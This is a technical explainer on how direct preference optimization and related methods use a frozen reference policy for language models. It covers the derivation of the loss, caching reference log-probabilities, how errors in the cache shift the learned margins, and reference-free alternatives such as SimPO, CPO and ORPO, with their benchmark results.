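# What is lost when preference optimization uses a stale, cached or missing reference policy

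## The reference policy in preference training

Preference training is a late stage in developing a language model. Developers first train the model to predict very large amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Most methods also penalize the model for moving away from a frozen earlier model, called the reference policy. The model being trained is called the learner.

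Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict human judgements, then uses its scores to train the learner. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once for RLHF and two for DPO, the learner and the reference. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a close variant, though he thinks it leads to a solid model rather than the best one.

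### Responses, pairs and rewards

A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy over tokens, the word fragments in which it writes, and so also over whole responses. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another survey with the title *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

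π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

These products are tiny. If a response has 100 tokens, each with probability one half, its probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so all the methods work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −69). *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action. This is a reasonable simplification for plain text, because the only thing that changes as the model writes is the text it has already written.

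The training data are triples: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). To learn from them one needs some assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

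P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / (exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt changes no choice probability, and DPO depends on this property.

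### The penalized objective and its solution

Training a model simply to maximize reward works badly. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding it back: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it learned, and an unrestrained learner may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

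E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets π move further from π_ref.

The objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they fit under one average, and since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

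J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is the reference's probability, scaled up for responses with high reward. Over all responses it does not add up to 1. It adds up to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

the normalizing constant or partition function. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective then reads, in a form that Zhang (2026) gives in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*,

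J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. With β = 0.5, it gives them 7%, 27% and 66%. A fourth response with zero probability under the reference would stay at zero for any finite reward, because the formula only multiplies the reference probabilities.

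### From the solution to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

So any reward corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy reveals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Subtracting the formula for y_l from the formula for y_w gives

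r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log Z(x).

The last two terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt and Z depends only on the prompt. Methods that learn from single scored responses cannot cancel Z this way. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) mentions two of them: DRO, which trains a model to estimate the missing baseline, and QRPO, which converts rewards to quantiles so that Z has a known formula.

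The remaining terms are easier to read in another order. Call a model's log-probability of the preferred response minus its log-probability of the rejected one its margin, and write Δ_θ for the learner's margin and Δ_ref for the reference's. Put the learner π_θ in the place of the unknown π\*, and ask for the learner under which the recorded choices are most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

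L = −E[ log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ) ],

where the average now runs over the pairs in the dataset. In Lambert's code the heart of it is four lines: compute the learner's margin, compute the reference's, subtract, and apply the logistic loss. For each pair the whole reference model has shrunk to a single number, Δ_ref, and this is what makes it possible to store the number and unload the model.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality. If the reference gives every response nonzero probability, then every reward function can be written this way in terms of a policy and the reference, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

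### What the reference does in each update

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the learner's parameters alters it fastest. Write u = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). The reference is frozen, so Δ_ref drops out when one differentiates u, and what remains is

∇L = −β · E[ σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

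The bracket on the right raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference policy doesn't appear in the bracket and acts only through the weight in front, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the update for this pair. (One appendix of the DPO paper prints this weight with the sign reversed; its main text and Lambert's derivation give the correct sign.) Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can cause the model to degenerate.

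At the start of training the learner usually equals the reference, so every pair has a weight of one half. The weights then diverge as training proceeds. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the learner's margin is 10 on each of two pairs. On the first pair the reference's margin was −20, because it gave the rejected response a much higher probability. The learner's margin is 30 higher than the reference's, so the weight has fallen to 0.05. On the second pair the reference's margin was +20. The learner's margin is 10 lower, so the weight has risen to 0.73. DPO weights the second pair much more heavily only because the reference's margins differ.

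In other words, the reference sets, for each pair, how large a margin is enough. If a share p of judges prefers y_w, the loss on that pair is smallest at

Δ_θ = Δ_ref + (1/β) · log( p/(1−p) ).

With p = 73% and β = 0.1, the learner's margin has to end 10 above the reference's, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 22,000. This increase can be spread over hundreds of tokens. When all judges agree, p is 1 and no finite margin is enough, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss whose target is Δ_ref + 1/(2β). Its gradient is zero when the learner's margin reaches the target and reverses beyond it. In both methods, an error in Δ_ref shifts the target margin by the same amount.

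### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two directions need different data. Song and colleagues define them this way:

Reverse KL: KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E over responses from the learner of log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Forward KL: KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = E over responses from the reference of log( π_ref(y|x) / π_θ(y|x) )

The penalty in the objective is the reverse KL, which grows when the learner produces outputs that the reference would almost never produce. The forward KL grows when the learner becomes unlikely to produce outputs that were common under the reference.

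Suppose the learner gives a strange response one time in ten, while the reference gives it one time in a million, and the two agree on the relative probabilities of all other responses. The reverse KL is then about 1.06, nearly all of it due to the strange response. The forward KL is about 0.11 and comes from the learner's slightly lower probabilities for the other responses. If we estimate the reverse KL from a thousand of the learner's samples, about a hundred will be the strange response, and the average log-ratio of learner to reference will be close to the true value. A thousand samples from the reference will almost certainly not include the strange response, and their average log-ratio will be about −0.11, which estimates the forward KL with its sign changed. Drawing more samples from the reference would only make this estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. If the samples come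 from a third source, the average generally estimates neither divergence.

A direct estimate of reverse KL needs responses from the current learner. An indirect estimate can reweight old samples by importance weights, but this has its own problems. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest direct estimator, which samples a response from the learner and adds up the log-ratios of its tokens. They also point out that if this sum is simply added to the loss and differentiated on the sampled responses, its gradient averages to zero and the penalty has no systematic effect. To restrain the learner, the gradient must account for how updates change which responses the learner produces, and placing the log-ratio in the reward achieves this.

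### Four policies that are easy to confuse

The formulas so far contain a learner and a reference. Real training runs involve up to three more roles, and papers do not name them consistently. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, a 2025 paper on reasoning with external environments, uses "reference" in one appendix for both the pre-trained model in the KL penalty and the model that generated the samples. The roles other than the learner are listed below.

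The **starting model** is the learner before its first preference update. The **reference policy** is the model whose probabilities appear in the objective's log-ratio. Liu and colleagues note that in practice developers set it to the fine-tuned starting model, but the algebra doesn't require this. The **behaviour policy** is whatever produced the responses in the data, which could be an earlier model, a different model, people, or a mixture. The **old policy** belongs to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm of RLHF. PPO collects a batch of samples, makes several updates on it, and computes the ratio π_θ/π_old for each token, where π_old is the learner before the first of those updates. It removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The old policy therefore restrains the learner only within a single round of updates, while a fixed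 reference does so throughout the run.

DPO's derivation assumes that the reference policy generated the responses, but in the summarization and dialogue experiments the behaviour policy was a different model. For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used human judgements of samples from a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of responses from a large model they could not identify. To reduce the mismatch, they made the reference by fine-tuning a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred responses. Drawing new responses during training still leaves the choice of reference open. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* points out that an online version of IPO samples responses from the current learner but keeps its reference fixed.

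*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) separates two roles of the old policy. The first is to correct for the source of the samples, which requires the behaviour policy, the one that generated them. The second is to limit the size of each update, which any recent policy can do. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman trained game-playing agents on deliberately outdated samples. Even slight staleness hurt performance when one policy filled both roles, but with two separate policies performance held up well until the samples were about eight rounds old.

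Language models add a further gap, because a fast inference engine usually generates the samples and separate training software computes the gradients. The two give slightly different probabilities even for identical weights. Di and Wu (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, accordingly split the full ratio in two:

π_θ / π_behaviour = (π_old / π_behaviour) · (π_θ / π_old)

When both policies in the first factor use the same version of the weights, that factor captures the discrepancy between the two pieces of software, and the second captures the updates made since that version. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) therefore recommends storing the sampling probabilities during generation, because recomputing them later may not give the same numbers.

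*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a long reasoning run in which all four can differ. The run trained on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code rather than on preference pairs, but the roles are the same. The team replaced the reference from time to time with a recent snapshot of the learner, and used each batch of samples for four updates. The table compares this run, partway through a batch and some time after the first replacement, with DPO's dialogue experiment.

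| Role | DPO dialogue experiment | NVIDIA reasoning run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on preferred responses | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Reference policy | The starting model | Snapshot of the learner from the latest replacement |
| Behaviour policy | An unidentified large model | Weights from the start of the batch, as the inference engine runs them |
| Old policy | None | The same weights, as the training software evaluates them |

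In this run the behaviour and old policies differ only because of software, but that difference can still cause problems. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, a guide to a later version of the recipe, lists it as a source of instability and corrects for it with importance weights. The gap widens in asynchronous training, where workers keep generating with an outdated copy of the weights while the learner updates its own. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of a widely used training library, gives stale checkpoints, replayed data and numerical precision as reasons for treating the two policies as separate. One model can also fill several roles on purpose. Zhang's method uses the behaviour policy as the reference, so it needs no separate reference model.

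### A penalty on one set of responses, a loss on another

The DPO derivation leaves a gap between the objective and the loss. The objective penalizes the reverse KL divergence from the reference, which is an average over the learner's own responses. The DPO loss, however, compares the learner and the reference only on the response pairs in the dataset.

If the learner matched the Bradley–Terry probabilities for every possible pair of responses, this would make no difference, because only π\* does so. But a real dataset has only a few pairs for each prompt. In the toy case with β = 1, if the data compare only A and B, in exactly the proportions that Bradley–Terry predicts, the loss is smallest whenever B is 1.36 times as probable as A. This is true of the ideal policy, with 28%, 38% and 34%, but also of a policy that gives C 99% and splits the last 1% between A and B in the same ratio. The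 two have the same loss, although the reverse KL is about 0.3 for the first and 2.2 for the second. Which one training reaches depends on how the network generalizes from A and B to C, and Δ_ref contains no information about C.

DPO can generalize well. In a controlled test, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to complete film reviews using several methods. They measured the KL from the reference separately, every 100 steps across 22 runs, and DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, though the model was small and the task narrow. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can leave the reverse KL infinite when the data cover only part of the possible responses.

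DPO is derived from an objective with a penalty computed on the learner's own responses, but its loss uses the reference only on logged responses. What a developer loses by storing the reference, letting it go stale, replacing it or dropping it depends on how much of the penalty's effect remains after that substitution, and on how much of the remaining effect requires correct reference values for the logged responses.

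## Caching the reference's probabilities

To use a cached reference, a developer runs the reference model over the whole dataset before the first update, stores the log-probabilities and removes the model from GPU memory. This works because a frozen model gives the same log-probabilities every time it scores the same text.

For each pair, the software feeds the reference the prompt followed by the preferred response and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It does the same for the rejected response and saves the two sums. After that, only the learner runs. When a pair comes up in training, the software looks up the two sums, subtracts one from the other to get Δ_ref, and computes the loss as usual.

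For the standard loss, storing Δ_ref alone would be enough. But some versions divide each response's log-ratio by the response's length, so that the logistic function receives

β · [ (log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)) / |y_w| − (log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)) / |y_l| ].

When the lengths |y_w| and |y_l| differ, the length-normalized loss needs both sums, because Δ_ref alone is not enough to compute it. This loss is the default in Open Instruct, the post-training code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), according to the documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*.

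### What caching saves

The cache is much smaller than the reference model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 trained with DPO on 259,922 pairs. Storing two numbers per pair, at 4 bytes each, takes about 2 megabytes, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter reference take 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

How much this lowers total memory depends on what else must be stored. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the reduction in peak memory at 50%, but the reduction is usually much smaller in full fine-tuning. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter for the learner: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy and the optimizer's two running averages. The reference needs only 2 bytes per parameter, because nothing updates it. Removing it cuts the total from 18 bytes to 16, or 11%, before counting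 the intermediate results of each step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that still saves 140 gigabytes, nearly the capacity of two 80-gigabyte GPUs. Lambert's figure fits better when the learner also needs little memory beyond its weights.

Caching can also save computation when training makes more than one pass over the data. With three passes, the default in Hugging Face's widely used training library TRL, the reference scores the data once instead of three times. With one pass, caching only moves the scoring to the beginning. Scoring can run in large batches because it computes no gradients. *Add OLMo-core based DPO training module* (finbarrtimbers, 2026), a change to Open Instruct, uses three times the training batch size for the scoring pass.

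Ai2 used caching in 2024 to free memory for DPO training of its 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure in Ai2's current code, where the initial policy scores the dataset before any update and training reads the stored scores. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports precomputed reference values for DPO on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 model. TRL offers caching but leaves it off by default (Hugging Face, *DPO Trainer*), so an ordinary TRL run computes the reference's values during training.

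### Adapters

Developers who train only an adapter don't need a cache to avoid keeping a second copy of the model. The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a layer's original weights W and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside them. Apart from a scaling factor, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx. Switching the adapter off removes BAx and leaves the original model, which can serve as the reference. This requires an extra forward pass at each step, but the reference can still score any text.

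The adapter-free model equals the starting model only if BA is zero at the start. The engineering log *dpo lora codex* records a rule enforcing this condition, under which the software accepts the adapter-free model as a LoRA reference only if B starts at zero. If a developer continues training an existing adapter, switching it off also removes what it learned before DPO, so the reference is an earlier model than intended. Keeping a frozen copy of the old adapter solves this and adds little overhead.

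### When caching changes nothing

A cached reference gives the same training run as one loaded in memory if the reference stays frozen, the responses stay fixed, the stored values match what the reference would compute during training, and the loss uses the reference only on the logged responses. Each pair then has the same Δ_ref, and so the same loss and gradient. With the same batches in the same order, the learner ends at the same weights, and therefore moves just as far from the starting model.

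Under the first condition, a developer who replaces the reference during training must also rebuild the cache. In TRL, the caching option cannot be used with the option for updating the reference.

The cache has no values for responses that the learner generates during training. TRL also rejects caching for streaming datasets, which it reads piece by piece. Even with a fixed dataset, the scoring pass has to reach every pair. Open Instruct's data loader at one point discarded the last, incomplete batch, which left entries of minus infinity in the cache. The fix by finbarrtimbers fills the last batch with repeated examples so that every pair is scored. A fault like this is easy to notice because subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity gives no valid number, so the loss becomes invalid as soon as training reaches an unscored pair.

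Matching values are harder to guarantee because the log-probability of a response depends on more than the model's weights. It also depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens; the chat template, which adds markers for the user's and the model's turns; and where the software cuts off long text. Suppose a developer builds a cache with a limit of 1,024 tokens and then trains with a limit of 2,048. If one response runs 300 tokens past the old limit, and the reference gives those tokens an average log-probability of −0.5, the stored sum is too high by 150. If dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is on while the cache is built, the cache stores one random draw as if it were the reference's fixed value. TRL turns dropout off by default in both models.

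Cached probabilities also depend on numerical settings. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) gives three reasons why inference engines and training software compute different probabilities from identical weights: they add terms in different orders, use different precision, and combine operations differently. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), which studies looped language models that apply the same layers several times, found differences even between two ways of scoring the same text on one GPU. In four comparisons, the largest differences in log-probability were between 0.13 and 1.33 with 16-bit numbers, and below 0.001 with 32-bit numbers. These are worst cases in an unusual kind of model, and typical errors are probably much smaller. But a response's log-probability includes the summed errors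 of hundreds of tokens, so the training software is a safer source for the cache than a fast inference engine.

The last condition holds for DPO and IPO, but not for a loss that also penalizes the reverse KL on fresh samples, as Song and colleagues propose. A cache can supply the reference probabilities for the DPO term of that loss, but computing the penalty requires the reference itself. One can also store the reference's full output distributions on selected inputs, though this takes far more space than two numbers per pair.

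Under all four conditions, the developer loses the ability to score text outside the cache. Held-out pairs can be cached too: *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes DPO runs that scored them along with the training pairs before the first update. But the learner's own new responses can't be scored in advance, and measuring the reverse KL requires the reference's scores for them. A developer who has kept the reference's weights, tokenizer and template can reload it to score new text, even after training has ended.

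### The effect of a mismatched cache

A mismatched cache contains log-probabilities computed with a different model, template, tokenizer or numerical setting than the intended reference. If the stored values for the chosen and rejected responses have errors e_w and e_l, the stored margin is Δ_ref + ε, where ε = e_w − e_l, so equal errors cancel.

Let g be the reward gap between the two responses. DPO's target for the learner's margin is g/β above the reference margin in the loss, which is now the stored one:

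Δ_θ = (Δ_ref + ε) + g/β.

β affects how far the learner should move from the reference, g/β, but not the error. Whatever its value, the learned margin is off by ε. The reason is that DPO multiplies the learner's margin and the reference's margin by the same β. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, analyses a version with a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is large enough, and gives the two margins separate coefficients, β for the learner and γ for the reference. The reference then sets a target margin of (γ/β) · Δ_ref, and an error of ε would move it by (γ/β) · ε. In DPO the two coefficients are equal.

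With β = 0.1 and g = 1, the intended shift is 10 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). If ε = 2, the learner's margin ends 12 nats above the reference's, and the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are about 7.4 times what they should be. That margin would be correct if 77% of judges had chosen the preferred response, but only 73% did. With β = 1, an error of the same size would be much more serious. The intended shift is only 1 nat, so an error of −2 would move the learner towards the rejected response, relative to the reference.

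These values assume that the learner can fit each pair separately and that the data reflect how often judges disagree. Most datasets record only one choice per pair, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. In that case, the error changes how much weight each pair gets in an update. At the first update, ε = 2 with β = 0.1 raises a pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.55. Errors that vary randomly between pairs may partly cancel, because all pairs update the same network.

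Systematic errors don't cancel. Suppose the stored values are too high by 0.01 per token. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, ε is 4 − 2 = 2. If the lengths are swapped, ε is −2. In both cases the error favours the longer response, so training with the cache pushes the learner towards longer outputs. The length-normalized loss removes this error, since 4/400 equals 2/200.

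Using a cache from a different model π′ amounts to ordinary DPO with π′ as the reference. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, warns in its documentation that cached values become invalid if the developer starts from a different model. For example, suppose a developer fine-tunes the starting model further, which raises its margin on some pair from 5 to 9, but keeps the old cache. If DPO is meant to raise the margin by 10, the target should be 19, but the old cache sets it at 15, which is only 6 above the new starting margin.

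Some developers deliberately choose a different reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* found that a stronger reference model can improve results, but only if it is similar to the model being trained. This is a reason to distrust an accidental mismatch even when the cached probabilities come from a better model.

### Checking the cache before the first update

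Before the first update, the learner is normally the same model as the intended reference. Its relative margin, Δ_θ minus the stored margin, should therefore be zero on every pair, apart from rounding, and the loss should be −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693. If the cache is faulty, the relative margin is −ε instead, so one pass over the data before training measures the error directly.

The mean loss is a much weaker test. The table shows it for β = 0.1 and errors of 2 nats.

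| Error in the stored margins | Mean loss | Mean relative margin | Mean size of relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 on every pair | 0.798 | −2 | 2 |
| −2 on every pair | 0.598 | +2 | 2 |
| +2 on half, −2 on half | 0.698 | 0 | 2 |

An error with the same sign on every pair shows up in the mean loss. When positive and negative errors balance, the mean loss rises by only 0.005, because pairs whose loss is too high offset pairs whose loss is too low. The mean relative margin is then exactly zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. The per-pair margins, or the average of their absolute values, do reveal it. Plotting the per-pair margins against the difference in length between the two responses would also expose a constant error per token.

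Standard logs can hide even the small rise. By default, TRL logs the loss as an average over ten steps, so the first logged value includes steps after the learner has started to change. A developer has to run the check separately, in the training software, before the first update.

If the margins are not zero, the next step is to check whether rounding explains them. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method that would also work here. It compares the log-probabilities an inference engine assigned to its own samples with those a second program assigns to the same tokens using the same weights, and it includes a 32-bit run as a control. If the gap nearly disappears when both programs use 32-bit numbers, rounding is probably the cause, while a gap that remains suggests a problem with the template, the tokenizer, the cut-off or the weights.

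The check only compares the cache with the learner. If both use the same wrong template, every margin is zero and the fault goes unnoticed. If the run resumes from a later checkpoint, or the reference differs from the starting model by design, the margins should not be zero. The developer then has to reload the intended reference, score a sample of pairs and compare the results with the stored values.

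## Training without a reference

A reference-free method has no reference probabilities in its loss, so the developer has nothing to store, load or refresh. Turning DPO into such a method takes one deletion. The loss on a pair is −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), and without the reference it becomes

−log σ( β Δ_θ ).

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) rewrites DPO as a reference-free loss with a required margin, βΔ_ref, that differs from pair to pair. Deleting the reference therefore removes exactly one number per pair, Δ_ref, which a cache would have held. Filling DPO's cache with zeros would give the same training run, so the deletion is equivalent to a mismatched cache with an error of ε = −Δ_ref on every pair.

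Removing the reference leaves the direction of each pair's update unchanged but makes its weight σ(−βΔ_θ). In DPO, every pair normally starts with a weight of one half, but without the reference, the starting weight depends on the starting model's margin. With β = 0.1, a pair with a starting margin of −20 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a margin of +20 gets 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the starting model gives the rejected response the higher probability.

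Removing the reference also changes the target margin. If 73% of judges prefer y_w, the target is 10 for both pairs, whatever the learner's starting margin. On the second pair, the learner's margin would have to fall from 20 to 10, which lowers the odds of the response that most judges preferred. DPO's target for that pair is 30.

Saving memory is a weak reason to drop the reference model, so the argument for dropping it has to rest on the quality of the trained model. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less peak memory without the reference than in an ordinary DPO run on eight GPUs, but they note that scoring the reference separately would close the memory gap.

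### The optimum without a reference

DPO's loss comes from an objective that penalizes the reverse KL from the reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* contains a proof that the plain reference-free loss comes, by the same steps, from an objective that rewards entropy:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] + β · H(π), where H(π) = −E_π[log π(y|x)].

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses and low when it nearly always gives the same one. Training on this kind of objective is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With π_ref taken out of DPO's derivation, the objective again equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), but now

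π\*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x,y)/β).

Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log π\*(y|x) + β log Z(x). The Z terms again cancel when two responses are compared, and replacing π\* with the learner gives the loss −log σ(βΔ_θ).

Removing the reference from the KL penalty leaves an entropy bonus, and the optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), which does not depend on the starting model. If there are N possible responses, the KL divergence of π from the uniform distribution over them is log N − H(π). Since log N is constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing distance from the uniform distribution. Training without a reference is therefore in effect training with a reference that gives every response the same probability, and so has a margin of zero on every preference pair.

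In the earlier toy case with β = 1, where responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy under the KL penalty gave them probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. Under the entropy objective, the best policy gives them 9%, 24% and 67%. Suppose we add a response D, with a reward of 0, that the reference would produce one time in a million. D has a probability of about one in two million under the KL penalty, but 8% under the entropy objective, the same as A.

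Real language has an enormous number of responses like D. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. For one good response to be as likely as all the gibberish combined, its reward must be higher by about 1,150β, or 115 when β = 0.1. By comparison, a reward gap of 2 means that 88% of judges prefer the higher-reward response. With a KL penalty, no such gap is necessary, because the reference already gives gibberish almost no probability.

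Reference-free training does not produce gibberish in practice because it ends far from this optimum. The learner starts as a competent model, takes small steps and stops early, and nothing else in the plain method keeps it close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate (the size of each step), preference data from many domains, and the tendency of language models to keep what they know while learning something new. Their main runs used learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ and made a single pass over the data, about 500 updates. They report a reasonably small KL from the starting model, though they measured it on held-out preferred responses instead of the learner's own.

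### What SimPO, CPO and ORPO add

The methods in use do not stop at the deletion. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), from Meng and colleagues, has the loss

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ).

SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, and it subtracts a fixed target margin γ. It divides by length because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. When the preferred response is longer, a loss on the totals can only rank the pair correctly by inflating the probability of long text. DPO partly avoids this because the reference's log-probability also falls with length, so the log-ratio cancels much of the effect.

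The margin γ replaces Δ_ref and has the same value for every pair. Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6 in one setting. With these values, a pair's weight falls to one half when the learner's average log-probability per token is 0.8 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, which means a typical token in the preferred response is about 2.2 times as probable.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning but stress that length normalization and the margin are practical additions from outside the derivation. Length normalization replaces β with β/|y|, which gives the two log Z terms different factors, so they cancel only if the responses are equally long.

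Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a method first used for machine translation, keeps the plain reference-free loss and adds a likelihood term with strength λ:

−log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − λ log π_θ(y_w|x).

The likelihood term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, applied to the preferred responses. The comparison can improve while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The likelihood term opposes this. It pulls the learner towards whatever wrote the preferred responses, which may be the starting model or a stronger one.

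Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also has a likelihood term, but compares odds. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, exp((1/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x)). The loss is

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log[ p(y_w)/(1−p(y_w)) ] − log[ p(y_l)/(1−p(y_l)) ] ).

If p is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, their odds are 1.5 and 1, and the second term depends on the ratio of those odds, which is 1.5. ORPO can start from a model that has had no fine-tuning, when there is no obvious reference to use. However, Meng and colleagues got better results by starting it from a fine-tuned model.

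### SimPO's results against DPO

In 2024, Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the Base settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained model and then trained it on UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. In the Instruct settings, they started with the released chat model, sampled five responses per prompt from it, and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and worst. They tuned the learning rate and the other hyperparameters for every method.

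The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. SimPO beat DPO on this score in all four settings, by between 3.8 and 6.4 points. In Mistral-Base, for example, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO scored 15.1%. SimPO also scored higher in all four settings on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical prompts, by between 1.2 and 7.5 points.

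In a later run on Gemma 2 9B, SimPO scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 67.8%. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with a better reward model, SimPO led DPO by 5.5 points in the length-controlled score, but the two tied at 47.5% in the raw win rate.

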